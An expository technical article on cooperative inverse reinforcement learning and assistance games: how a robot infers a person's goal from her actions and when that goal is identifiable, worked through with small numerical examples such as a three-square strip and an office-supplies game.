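# How people signal goals to robot learners, and when those goals can be identified

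## The learning game and its terms

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working on a shared task whose goal only the person knows. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, with or without a body. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal version of value alignment, the problem of how to build machines that pursue what their users actually want. Both players receive the same reward, and the robot gets more of it once it knows the person's goal. The person therefore has a reason to act informatively and the robot has a reason to pay attention, even though the game has no explicit rules for teaching or learning.

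Later papers mostly call the model an assistance game. For a long time, researchers solved only toy versions with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft house-building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

Whether the robot can work out the goal depends on both how the person actually chooses her actions and how the robot assumes she chooses them.

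### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A reward function gives a number to each thing that can happen, and an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule for picking actions in each state, and its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards.

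Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Behaviour alone isn't enough for this, so an IRL algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards give rise to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the models in common use are rather simple, and that a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would amount to solving much of psychology.

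The simplest behavioural model is the expert demonstration, in which the person maximises her own reward as if no robot were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to basing alignment on this model. The first is that a robot that copied a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of serving the person. The second, which is harder to fix, is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn will show it where the spare supplies are and explain what happens to a pot left on the hot plate, but an expert demonstration includes neither.

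People also make mistakes, so most of the literature softens the expert into a *Boltzmann-rational* chooser, who takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of } a \text{ under } \theta)$$

θ is the goal, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If one of two actions is better by one point, she picks it half the time when β = 0, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and more than 99% of the time when β = 5. In the limit of infinite β, she always takes a best action, choosing evenly among ties.

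With a behavioural model in hand, the robot can learn by Bayes' rule. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible goal. When it sees an action, it multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that action under that goal, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid \theta) \times b(\theta)$$

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot watches a person walk to her destination. The robot knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on, but not whether the grass is. If the grass is fine, she has no preference and takes each half the time. If it is off limits, she always takes the pavement. The robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement. She would always do this if the grass were off limits, but only half the time if it were fine, so the robot's belief that the grass is fine drops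 from 1/2 to 1/3. If she had stepped on the grass, that belief would have risen to 1.

### The rules of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of world states $S$, which both players can see;
- two action sets, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, and one shared reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on which goal is the true one;
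- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability of each combination of starting state and goal;
- the discount factor γ.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from the prior, and θ stays fixed throughout the game. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They both get the same reward, and the world moves to its next state.

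The robot's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards. The rewards count towards its score, but the robot can't observe them. If it saw them, it could often work out the goal directly and wouldn't need the human's behaviour.

The order of moves differs between papers. In the 2016 version, the human and the robot act at the same time. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she chooses hers, on the grounds that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first, so the robot can use her signal in the same step.

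A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward on average over the prior. A *best response*, a weaker notion, is the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy is held fixed. If the human gives expert demonstrations, the robot's best response is to use IRL to infer her goal on that assumption, then act on the result. In general, though, she shouldn't give expert demonstrations to such a robot.

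### Why the robot's belief is enough

Games in which partners see different things are generally very hard to solve. They are called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, and the general algorithms for them take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Much of the difficulty is that each player has to track what the other may have seen. In a game like CIRL, this could continue indefinitely, because the human must think about the robot's belief, the robot about her belief about its belief, and so on.

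CIRL avoids this difficulty because the players' information differs in only one item, θ, which the human sees once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a device from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and instructs them before each step. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the human a rule instead of an action, such as "if the grass is fine, walk on the grass; if it isn't, take the pavement." The robot has no private information, so the coordinator tells it which action to take. The coordinator then learns about θ from the action the human takes.

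There is now only one decision-maker, and it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem of planning under uncertainty. The hidden state pairs the world state with the goal, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the original game, some policy in the single-agent problem earns the same reward, so solving either problem solves the other.

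The robot's belief is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that leaves out nothing useful. A planner in a POMDP needs only its current belief about the hidden state. Here the world state is visible, so the relevant belief is about θ. Two histories that end in the same world state with the same belief offer the same prospects, so no policy can gain by treating them differently. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the world state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those two and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the stronger claim that an optimal human needs only the state and θ. The corollary as stated also includes the robot's belief, which seems necessary in general because the best way to teach the robot depends on what it already believes.

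The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator must choose among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. With three human actions, ten goals give 59,049 rules and twenty goals give about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this factor by having the planner work out the human's best action directly from the robot's intended responses, without searching through her rules.

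A more basic limitation is that the players have no coordinator. They could achieve the optimal pair if they agreed on their policies before the human saw θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in practice because nobody can program the person. Real partners need some other way to reach a *convention*, a mapping from goals to signals that each uses and expects the other to use.

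### Literal and pedagogic humans, literal and pragmatic robots

One way is to start from a human who ignores the robot and reason upwards.

A *literal human* pursues her goal without considering what the robot infers. A *literal robot* assumes the human is literal. The robot in the grass example whose belief that the grass is fine fell to 1/3 is a literal robot.

A *pedagogic human* chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. If the grass is fine, she now walks on it every time. The pavement would suit her equally well, but seeing her there would leave a literal robot in doubt about the grass. A *pragmatic robot* assumes she is pedagogic. When it sees her on the pavement, it reasons that she would have used the grass if she could, and its belief that the grass is fine falls to 0. Fisac and colleagues take the word "pragmatic" from the study of language, where a pragmatic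 listener asks why the speaker chose those words.

Papers number these levels differently. Milli and Dragan put the literal human and literal robot at level 0 and the other two at level 1. (They also call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic".) Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the levels from 0 for the literal human to 3 for the pragmatic robot. A level 1 robot is therefore pragmatic in one paper and literal in the other, so it is safer to use the names.

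Researchers also disagree about what a pedagogic human wants, or at least model it differently. In the basic version that Milli and Dragan set out, she is a pure teacher who favours demonstrations that lead the literal robot to put a high probability on the true goal. In the model of Fisac and colleagues, she wants the task done well, and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will be more helpful. She won't bother to correct a mistake that would never have affected anything, whereas the pure teacher may go to some trouble to do so.

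The reasoning could continue past the pragmatic robot, with the human anticipating that robot, the robot anticipating that human, and so on. Fisac and colleagues instead look for a fixed point, where the human's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting already fit each other and another round of reasoning would change neither. They note that a game may have more than one fixed point.

### Three strengths of identification

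"The robot learned the goal" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others. For example, a robot's owner might lose c points each time it crosses a certain lawn and 3 points each time it goes round. Only she knows that c is 5.

The strongest result would be for the robot to learn θ exactly, which here means learning that c is 5.

It could also learn θ *up to goals that call for the same behaviour*. If the robot only ever encounters this lawn, it should go round whether c is 4, 5 or 50. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function f of the reward function, and whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward as another function g. Two reward functions with the same f can't be told apart even with infinite data, but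 this does no harm if they also have the same g. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar allowance in its definition of success, which requires an algorithm to output a reward function equivalent to the true one unless the true one is constant. The exception is needed because an agent with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that has some.

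The weakest result is that the robot learns *enough to choose its best action*. Suppose it has narrowed c down to 5 or 0, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These two goals call for opposite behaviour, so the robot hasn't identified the goal in either of the stronger senses. But crossing loses 4.5 points in expectation and going round loses 3, so the robot rightly goes round. The same choice would be right for any probability of c = 5 above 0.6.

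How precisely a robot must identify the goal depends on how it will use what it learns. In a park where the robot loses 20 points by going round, it should cross if c is 5 but not if c is 50, so a robot that has learned only that c is more than 3 can't tell whether to cross. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish using IRL to imitate someone, which doesn't require inferring her real preferences, from using it to understand what she wants, which does.

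Some recent theory sets a weaker goal than exact recovery. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery with "strategic identifiability" in a setting where a leader learns the reward of a follower who responds to the leader. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games and measures regret rather than what the assistant has learned. Regret here is the gap between the reward the two players earned and a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight.

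### When signals are enough

A *signal* is any human action or utterance from which the robot updates its belief. Take the friendliest case. Θ is finite, the robot's model of the human is correct, its prior rules out no goal, and it receives signal after signal, each independent of the others given the goal. Then one condition settles whether the robot will eventually find the exact θ: **every two goals must give different probability distributions over signals.**

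Each signal x multiplies the odds of the true goal θ against a rival θ′ by $P(x \mid \theta)/P(x \mid \theta')$. If the two distributions are identical, this ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. If they differ, the average logarithm of the ratio when θ is true is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is positive. Individual signals can still favor θ′, but over many signals the logarithm of the odds grows without limit and the belief in θ tends to 1. With more than two goals, the same argument applies to each rival separately, and the rival whose signals are distributed most like those of the true goal determines how quickly the belief in θ tends to 1.

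The pace can be slow. Suppose there are two goals and two signals, and that one of the signals has probability 0.6 under the true goal and 0.4 under the other. A Boltzmann-rational human with a β of about 0.4 would behave like this if each goal made a different one of her two actions better by one point. The average gain per observation is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081 \text{ nats},$$

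where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Getting from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 57 observations. That is an average, and the scatter around it is wide: after 57 observations the odds would still be short of 99 to 1 in roughly half of all runs. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the gain would be about 1.76 nats per observation, and three signals would typically do. A human who makes her behaviour differ more sharply from one goal to another can therefore save the robot a great deal of watching.

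The robot can be certain of the goal after a single signal, whatever the goal, only if **no signal is possible under two goals**. Different distributions over signals are not enough. In the grass example, the pedagogic human meets this condition, but the literal human does not, because she might take the pavement under either goal. A Boltzmann-rational human with a finite β never strictly meets it, since she takes every action with some nonzero probability under every goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore state their one-signal result as a limit: if the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal are never best for another, the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty as β grows.

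In real games, the human's signals are not independent. A robot can treat a literal human as a fixed part of its environment, but not a human who plans around its belief. Malik and colleagues explain that what she does now depends on what the robot will do later, which depends in turn on how it interprets her current action. In the model of Fisac and colleagues, the probability of each human action therefore depends on the robot's current belief as well as on the goal and the state of the world. The robot can still update by Bayes' rule, but it has to use the probabilities that apply at that belief, and the figure of 57 no longer applies. For example, once the robot is nearly sure that the grass is fine, a pedagogic human has little left to teach and may well go back to taking the pavement half the time. If the robot kept interpreting every walk on the pavement as a new warning about the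 grass, it would abandon a correct belief.

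## What watching an expert leaves undetermined

Suppose a robot only watches while a literal human does a task without trying to teach the robot. Even if it watches forever and has the right model of how she acts, her behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Some of them would make the robot behave very badly in other environments.

A strip of three squares is enough to show most of this. From left to right, they are a gate, a lawn and a bench. At each step a person goes left or right, staying where she is if she walks into the wall at either end. She earns 4 points for each step she begins on the bench and nothing for steps she begins elsewhere. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, always going right is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points from the bench, 4 from the lawn and 2 from the gate. An expert therefore always goes right. The robot knows the layout and γ, and sees which way she goes from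 each square, but it doesn't know how many points each square earns.

### Many reasons for walking to the bench

An expert who always goes right might have no preferences at all, in which case any other choice would be just as good to her. Researchers have known about this problem since Ng and Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Watching her in more environments can't rule this possibility out. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observations in any set of environments.

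Her behaviour also doesn't determine the units of the reward. She would behave the same if the bench earned 40 points instead of 4, or if every square earned 7 points more. Amin and Singh consider this kind of ambiguity superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They prove that two non-constant rewards on the same states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They therefore rescale each reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, and ask the robot to find only the rescaled reward.

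A more serious gap is what the robot can learn about how she feels about the lawn. Suppose each step that begins there earns y points. If she always goes right, the lawn is worth y + 4 and the gate is worth half of that. Going right from the gate is optimal as long as the lawn is worth at least as much as the gate, which means y ≥ −4. Staying on the bench is optimal as long as 8 ≥ y + 4, which means y ≤ 4. (Going right from the lawn only requires y ≤ 12.) Any y from −4 to 4 therefore fits her behavior, so however often the robot watches her cross the lawn, it can't tell whether she likes the lawn almost as much as she likes the bench or dislikes it almost that much.

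In general, the rewards that fit an optimal policy are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities like these, which the robot can compute from the environment and the policy. Amin and Singh credit this theorem to Ng and Russell. Earlier algorithms mostly dealt with the ambiguity by adding a rule to pick one solution, such as the reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. The reward the robot infers then depends as much on the rule as on her behaviour.

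### Potential shaping

Some rewards look nothing like the original and still give the same optimal behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. Take Φ = 6 on the lawn and 0 on the other two squares. A move onto the lawn then gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 points and a move off it loses 6. The totals in the table include the reward for the move and the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards.

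| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate to lawn | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawn to gate | 0 | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| Lawn to bench | 0 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| Bench to lawn | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay on the bench | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With the shaped reward, staying on the bench is still worth 8 points in total and stepping off is still worth 6. She would seem to have a strong taste for the lawn if we looked only at immediate rewards, because stepping off earns 7 points at once and staying earns 4, but she would lose 6 points when she left the lawn. On the lawn, both totals have dropped by 6, so going right is still better by 3.

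This works because the extra terms cancel along any path. The potential of each square she passes through is added when she arrives and subtracted when she leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the potential of the starting square remains, so the total discounted reward of every path from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

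### What an expert's mistakes reveal

A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals more about her reward than a perfect one. With β = 1, she goes right 73% of the time from the gate, where going right is better by 1 point, 95% of the time from the lawn, where it is better by 3, and 88% of the time from the bench, where it is better by 2. A robot that knows β can calculate these differences from the frequencies. It can rule out the zero reward, which would have her going left half the time, and recover the scale, since doubling the points would make her mistakes rarer. If her decision process is unknown and the robot must learn β too, it can't recover the scale. If the robot knows β, the points for the gate and the bench, and that the reward depends only on the square, the frequencies also determine y. For example, if she stayed on the bench only 73% of the time, y would be 2.

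Shaping survives, though. It changes both totals on a square by the same amount, so it leaves the gaps and therefore the frequencies alone.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisy expert's policy. Their expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that she gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and takes this into account when she plans. Her choice probabilities π(a|s) satisfy

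$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where V(s) is the value of state s, including future bonuses, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a there. The latter is the immediate reward f(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting that in and solving for f gives

$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The robot can observe the expert's policy π and the transition probabilities T, but not her value function v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, there is exactly one reward f for which π is her optimal policy and v is her value function. Changing v changes f by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states.

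Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. The strip has three squares and two actions, so f consists of six numbers. The policy supplies only three, because the two probabilities on each square add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, one for each square.

One member of this family has v = 0 everywhere. With β = 1, its rewards for going right and left are −0.31 and −1.31 at the gate, −0.05 and −3.05 on the lawn, and −0.13 and −2.13 on the bench. These rewards fit the three frequencies perfectly, and they imply that she dislikes going left, especially on the lawn, and doesn't care where she ends up. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way.

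Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational expert and an entropy-regularised one leave the same ambiguity about the reward. They also allowed the reward to depend on the next state, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose the lawn is icy, so that a step right from it reaches the bench half the time and slips back to the gate the other half. Her choices depend only on the average reward for that step. An average of 2 could mean 4 points for reaching the bench and 0 for slipping, or −96 for reaching the bench and 100 for slipping. Skalse and Abate point out that the analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues miss this ambiguity because their rewards don't depend on the next state.

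### When a second environment settles the matter

The trouble with v is that her behaviour mixes what she wants now with what she expects later. Changing how much the future counts, or where her actions lead, can separate the two. Cao and colleagues consider two noisy experts with the same reward f(s,a) but different discount factors γ and γ̃, or different transition probabilities T and T̃. They call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

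$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. If the pair passes this test, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both. The constant doesn't matter, since it never affects her choices.

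On the strip, it is enough for the robot to also watch a less patient expert, whose γ is 0.2. Comparing the two moves available from each square shows that 0.5w and 0.2w̃ must differ by the same constant on all three squares. The equation then requires w and w̃ to differ by that constant too, and both conditions can hold only if w and w̃ are constant. When γ is 0.5, the expert stays on the bench 88% of the time under both the original reward and the shaped one. When γ is 0.2, she stays 69% of the time under the original reward but only 30% under the shaped one, which gives her 7 points for stepping off.

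A second environment doesn't always help. If a hedge goes up between the lawn and the bench and γ stays at 0.5, a shaping term whose potential is the same in both places takes the same values as before, because the hedge only affects movement between them. The robot still can't rule that term out.

Even a pair that passes may be of little practical use. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49 also pass, but the robot must estimate the policies from finite data. When the environments are that similar, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues describe this in terms of the conditioning of the system of equations.

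If the robot knows that the reward depends only on the state, a single environment can be enough. Cao and colleagues show that when each move has only one possible outcome, a noisy expert's policy determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if she can reach either one in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. On the strip, she can reach either the gate or the lawn in one step from the gate, and either the gate or the bench in one step from the lawn, so all three are linked. Without the moves into the walls, however, the lawn would be her only option from any square next to it. It would then not be linked to any other state, and the reward would again be ambiguous.

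### A learner that chooses the environments

Amin and Singh go further and let the learner design the environments. Their expert makes no mistakes, so each observation shows only which option she prefers, and the learner has to find out how much she prefers it by offering gambles. Say the gate is worth 0, the bench 4 and the lawn 1.2, and the learner already knows that the gate is her worst square and the bench her best. The learner makes both squares impossible to leave. On the lawn, she can either stay for good or take a gamble that sends her to the bench with probability p and otherwise to the gate. She should gamble if p is above 0.3. She gambles at p = 1/2, stays at 1/4 and gambles at 3/8, so the lawn's value is between 1/4 and 3/8 of the way from the gate's to the bench's. After seven such environments, the learner knows this fraction to within 0.01.

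The learner can run this search on every other state at the same time, and it finds the best and worst states by offering her choices between pairs of them. With d states and a tolerance of ε, it therefore needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments. This recovers everything about her reward that optimal behaviour could reveal, unless she has no preferences.

Nobody has this much control over the world. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic, and also study a learner that can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. In their simulations, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. When the learner watched the agent in a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 points. When the learner can use several mazes, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new one to rule out as many of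 the remaining candidate reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that the number of mazes this greedy method needs is within a logarithmic factor of what the best possible plan would need for nearly the same result.

### Which gaps matter for which use

Nearly all of the remaining ambiguity about the expert's goal is harmless if a robot only needs an optimal policy for the environment where it watched the expert. Skalse and colleagues found that almost every source of data is good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

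A person who compares paths and never makes a mistake reveals only the order of her preferences. If she ranks the bench above the lawn and the lawn above the gate, the robot still doesn't know whether she would prefer the lawn for certain or a coin toss between the other two. It needs to know this whenever actions have uncertain outcomes. A person who makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes tells the robot more, because she errs more often when she values the two options more equally. The robot can learn from this only if her errors follow exactly that distribution and it sees each comparison many times.

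Prospects are much worse for a robot that moves to a new environment. When the ice on the lawn melts, a step right always reaches the bench. That step is worth 4 points under one of the rewards above and −96 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give the new step any expected value. The theorem covers every source of data that reveals no more than the values of her actions, including perfect and noisy demonstrations. It relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. If the robot knows that the reward depends only on the current square, the melting ice causes no such problem.

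### Other players as part of the environment

When several people interact, each person's behaviour is part of the others' environment. This makes their goals harder to infer, but it also means that changing how some people behave can vary another person's environment without rebuilding it. Recent work on games uses both facts.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions under which equilibrium behaviour determines the players' rewards. These conditions require the observations to supply enough independent equations. Where they fail, the method returns the whole set of rewards that fit. This shows the uncertainty that a single guess would hide, but someone still has to decide how to act on it.

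*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies agents who each care about their own reward and, to an unknown and possibly negative degree, about everyone else's. Even when the robot knows how altruistic everyone is, it can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. But regrouping the agents changes what each one's actions lead to, as a new environment would. If the robot sees each agent in two groups that differ enough to meet a rank condition, it can work out every agent's altruism exactly and every reward up to a constant.

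They tested this on simulated agents, including three chefs who worked in pairs and slightly disliked helping each other. Their best method inferred the rewards with an error of 0.016 when given data from all three pairs and 0.225 when given the same total amount of data from one pair, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In another set of random games, though, a different method estimated altruism almost as well from one group (an error of 0.059) as from four (0.040). They add that their rank condition is hard to verify in practice.

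A robot can also provide the variety itself by changing how it acts. Suppose a robot decides how often to mow, and a woman must choose between sitting on a bench and going home before she knows whether it will mow that day. Going home is worth 0. When the robot mows on half of all days, she chooses the bench 88% of the time, so under a logistic choice model with β = 1, the bench must be worth 2 points on average. It could be worth 2 whether or not the robot mows, or 4 on quiet days and 0 on mowing days. The robot can't distinguish these possibilities while it keeps to the same schedule. If it mowed every day, she would choose the bench 88% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

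Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi study this kind of game in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, with a leader in the robot's place and a noisy follower in the person's. They prove that in some games, if the leader sticks to a single policy while watching, no amount of data can guarantee that it will end up with a nearly optimal policy, whichever policy it sticks to. This is stronger than proving that the leader can't recover the exact reward, because strategic identifiability requires only a reward that would lead it to choose well.

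They propose that the leader vary its policy. After each response, the leader re-estimates the follower's reward, then picks the policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. After K interactions, the leader's loss from acting on its estimate is proportional to about 1/√K, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a preliminary phase whose length can be exponential in the size of the follower's rewards and in the follower's reliability, although the algorithm can run without this phase. The proofs cover only one-move games played repeatedly, and the main test was a simulated contest between rangers and poachers. Still, the robot in an assistance game is the human's partner, so it can also learn by changing its own behaviour.

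### Would a cooperative human bother to signal the difference?

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects that CIRL keeps both players in one environment, so the ambiguity of IRL remains, and suggests combining CIRL with multiple tasks. Whether the players should care about this ambiguity is a separate question. The argument that follows is an inference from the results above, and none of these papers makes it.

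Suppose the rewards for two goals, θ and θ′, differ by a shaping term, and the game starts from a fixed state and continues indefinitely. Whatever the human and the robot do, their total reward under θ′ is their total under θ minus Φ(s₀), so both goals rank all pairs of policies in the same order. The same is true from any later state, so the robot's best action never depends on how it divides its belief between θ and θ′, even if it is also considering other goals. The human gains nothing by helping the robot tell the two apart, and she shouldn't do so if it would reduce her reward at all. This ambiguity therefore gives her no reason to depart from an expert demonstration. She has reason to teach only when the robot might confuse goals that call for different actions from it.

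Rescaling a goal's rewards matters more, because it can change what the robot should do. Suppose the robot can put a parasol at one end of the strip, which raises her reward there by half if she likes that end. The robot assigns equal probability to a goal where the bench is worth 4 points and one where the gate is worth 6. It should put the parasol at the gate, where the expected gain is 1.5 points per step spent there, against 1 at the bench. Doubling the bench goal's reward to 8 would raise the expected gain there to 2 and make the bench the better place. While the robot is unsure of the goal, its best choice may therefore depend on the scale, which a perfect expert's behaviour never reveals.

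The argument about shaping also fails if the human chooses where to start, because Φ(s₀) is then no longer the same for every plan. With the original reward, she would rather start on the lawn (4 points) than at the gate (2 points), but with the shaped reward, she would prefer the gate (2 points) to the lawn (−2 points). The argument fails too if the game stops after a few moves, because the potential of the last square doesn't cancel. With one move left, she would step off the bench for 7 points with the shaped reward, but she has no reason to with the original. For games that end, Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in the final states.

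The most important failure comes when the robot applies what it has learned in a different environment. Without the moves into the walls, she can never stand still, and the shaped rewards in the table are 3 at the gate, −6 on the lawn and 7 on the bench, whichever way she goes. A robot that assumes rewards depend only on the square could settle on these three numbers, and they would do no harm while those moves are unavailable. Once the moves are restored, staying at the gate for good earns 3 points per step and is worth 6, while crossing to the bench and staying there is worth 3 − 3 + 3.5 = 3.5. The robot would try to keep her at the gate, when she wants to be on the bench.

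The mistake was to assign the extra points to the square instead of the move. A true shaping term would add nothing for standing still at the gate, so shaping itself did not cause the problem. If the players know that they will later use a strip where she can stand still, that strip is part of their game. The two rewards then no longer rank all policies the same way, so she has a reason to show the robot which reward is hers.

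## Teaching a robot that expects an expert

An expert demonstration leaves much of the goal unclear, so a person who knows a robot is learning from her may do better to show it something else, even if she gives up some reward to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-move game about office supplies to prove that this can happen. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the full solution to the game.

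### The office-supplies game

A person makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, and the robot's prior is uniform between 0 and 1.

This is an *apprenticeship game*, a CIRL game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. Here each phase lasts one move.

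An expert considers only the reward from her own two items, which is 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, and Hadfield-Menell assumes that she makes one of each.

The robot has no further chance to learn, and the reward is linear in θ. Its expected points from any action therefore depend only on the mean of its belief, and it should act as if θ were equal to that mean. If it assumes that the human is an expert, its options are worth the following:

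| Human makes | Robot's belief about θ | Mean | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Uniform, 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 67.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| One of each | Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | Uniform, 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 50 | 67.5 |

So it replies to two staples with 90 staples, to one of each with 50 of each, and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips.

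Now suppose the human anticipates these replies. She is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, which are worth

$$92(1-\theta), \qquad 51, \qquad 92\theta.$$

The middle option is at least as good as the first when θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as the last when θ ≤ 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between those values (roughly 0.446 to 0.554), while an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

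At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples earn 1.02 points immediately and one of each earns 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92 points. If she makes one of each instead, the total is 51. She loses 0.02 points on her own move but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

This proves the theorem that in some apprenticeship games, an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that responds optimally to experts. The theorem only shows that such games exist, and even in this one the expert's choice is still right for 82/92 of the prior, or about 89%.

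### What the robot learns from one of each

The robot's replies still make sense if it learns how the human really chooses. After two staples, it believes that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are worth about 70 points on average. After one of each, it believes that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, and making 50 of each is still best. The robot's new beliefs lead to the same actions as before, so neither player has a reason to do anything different.

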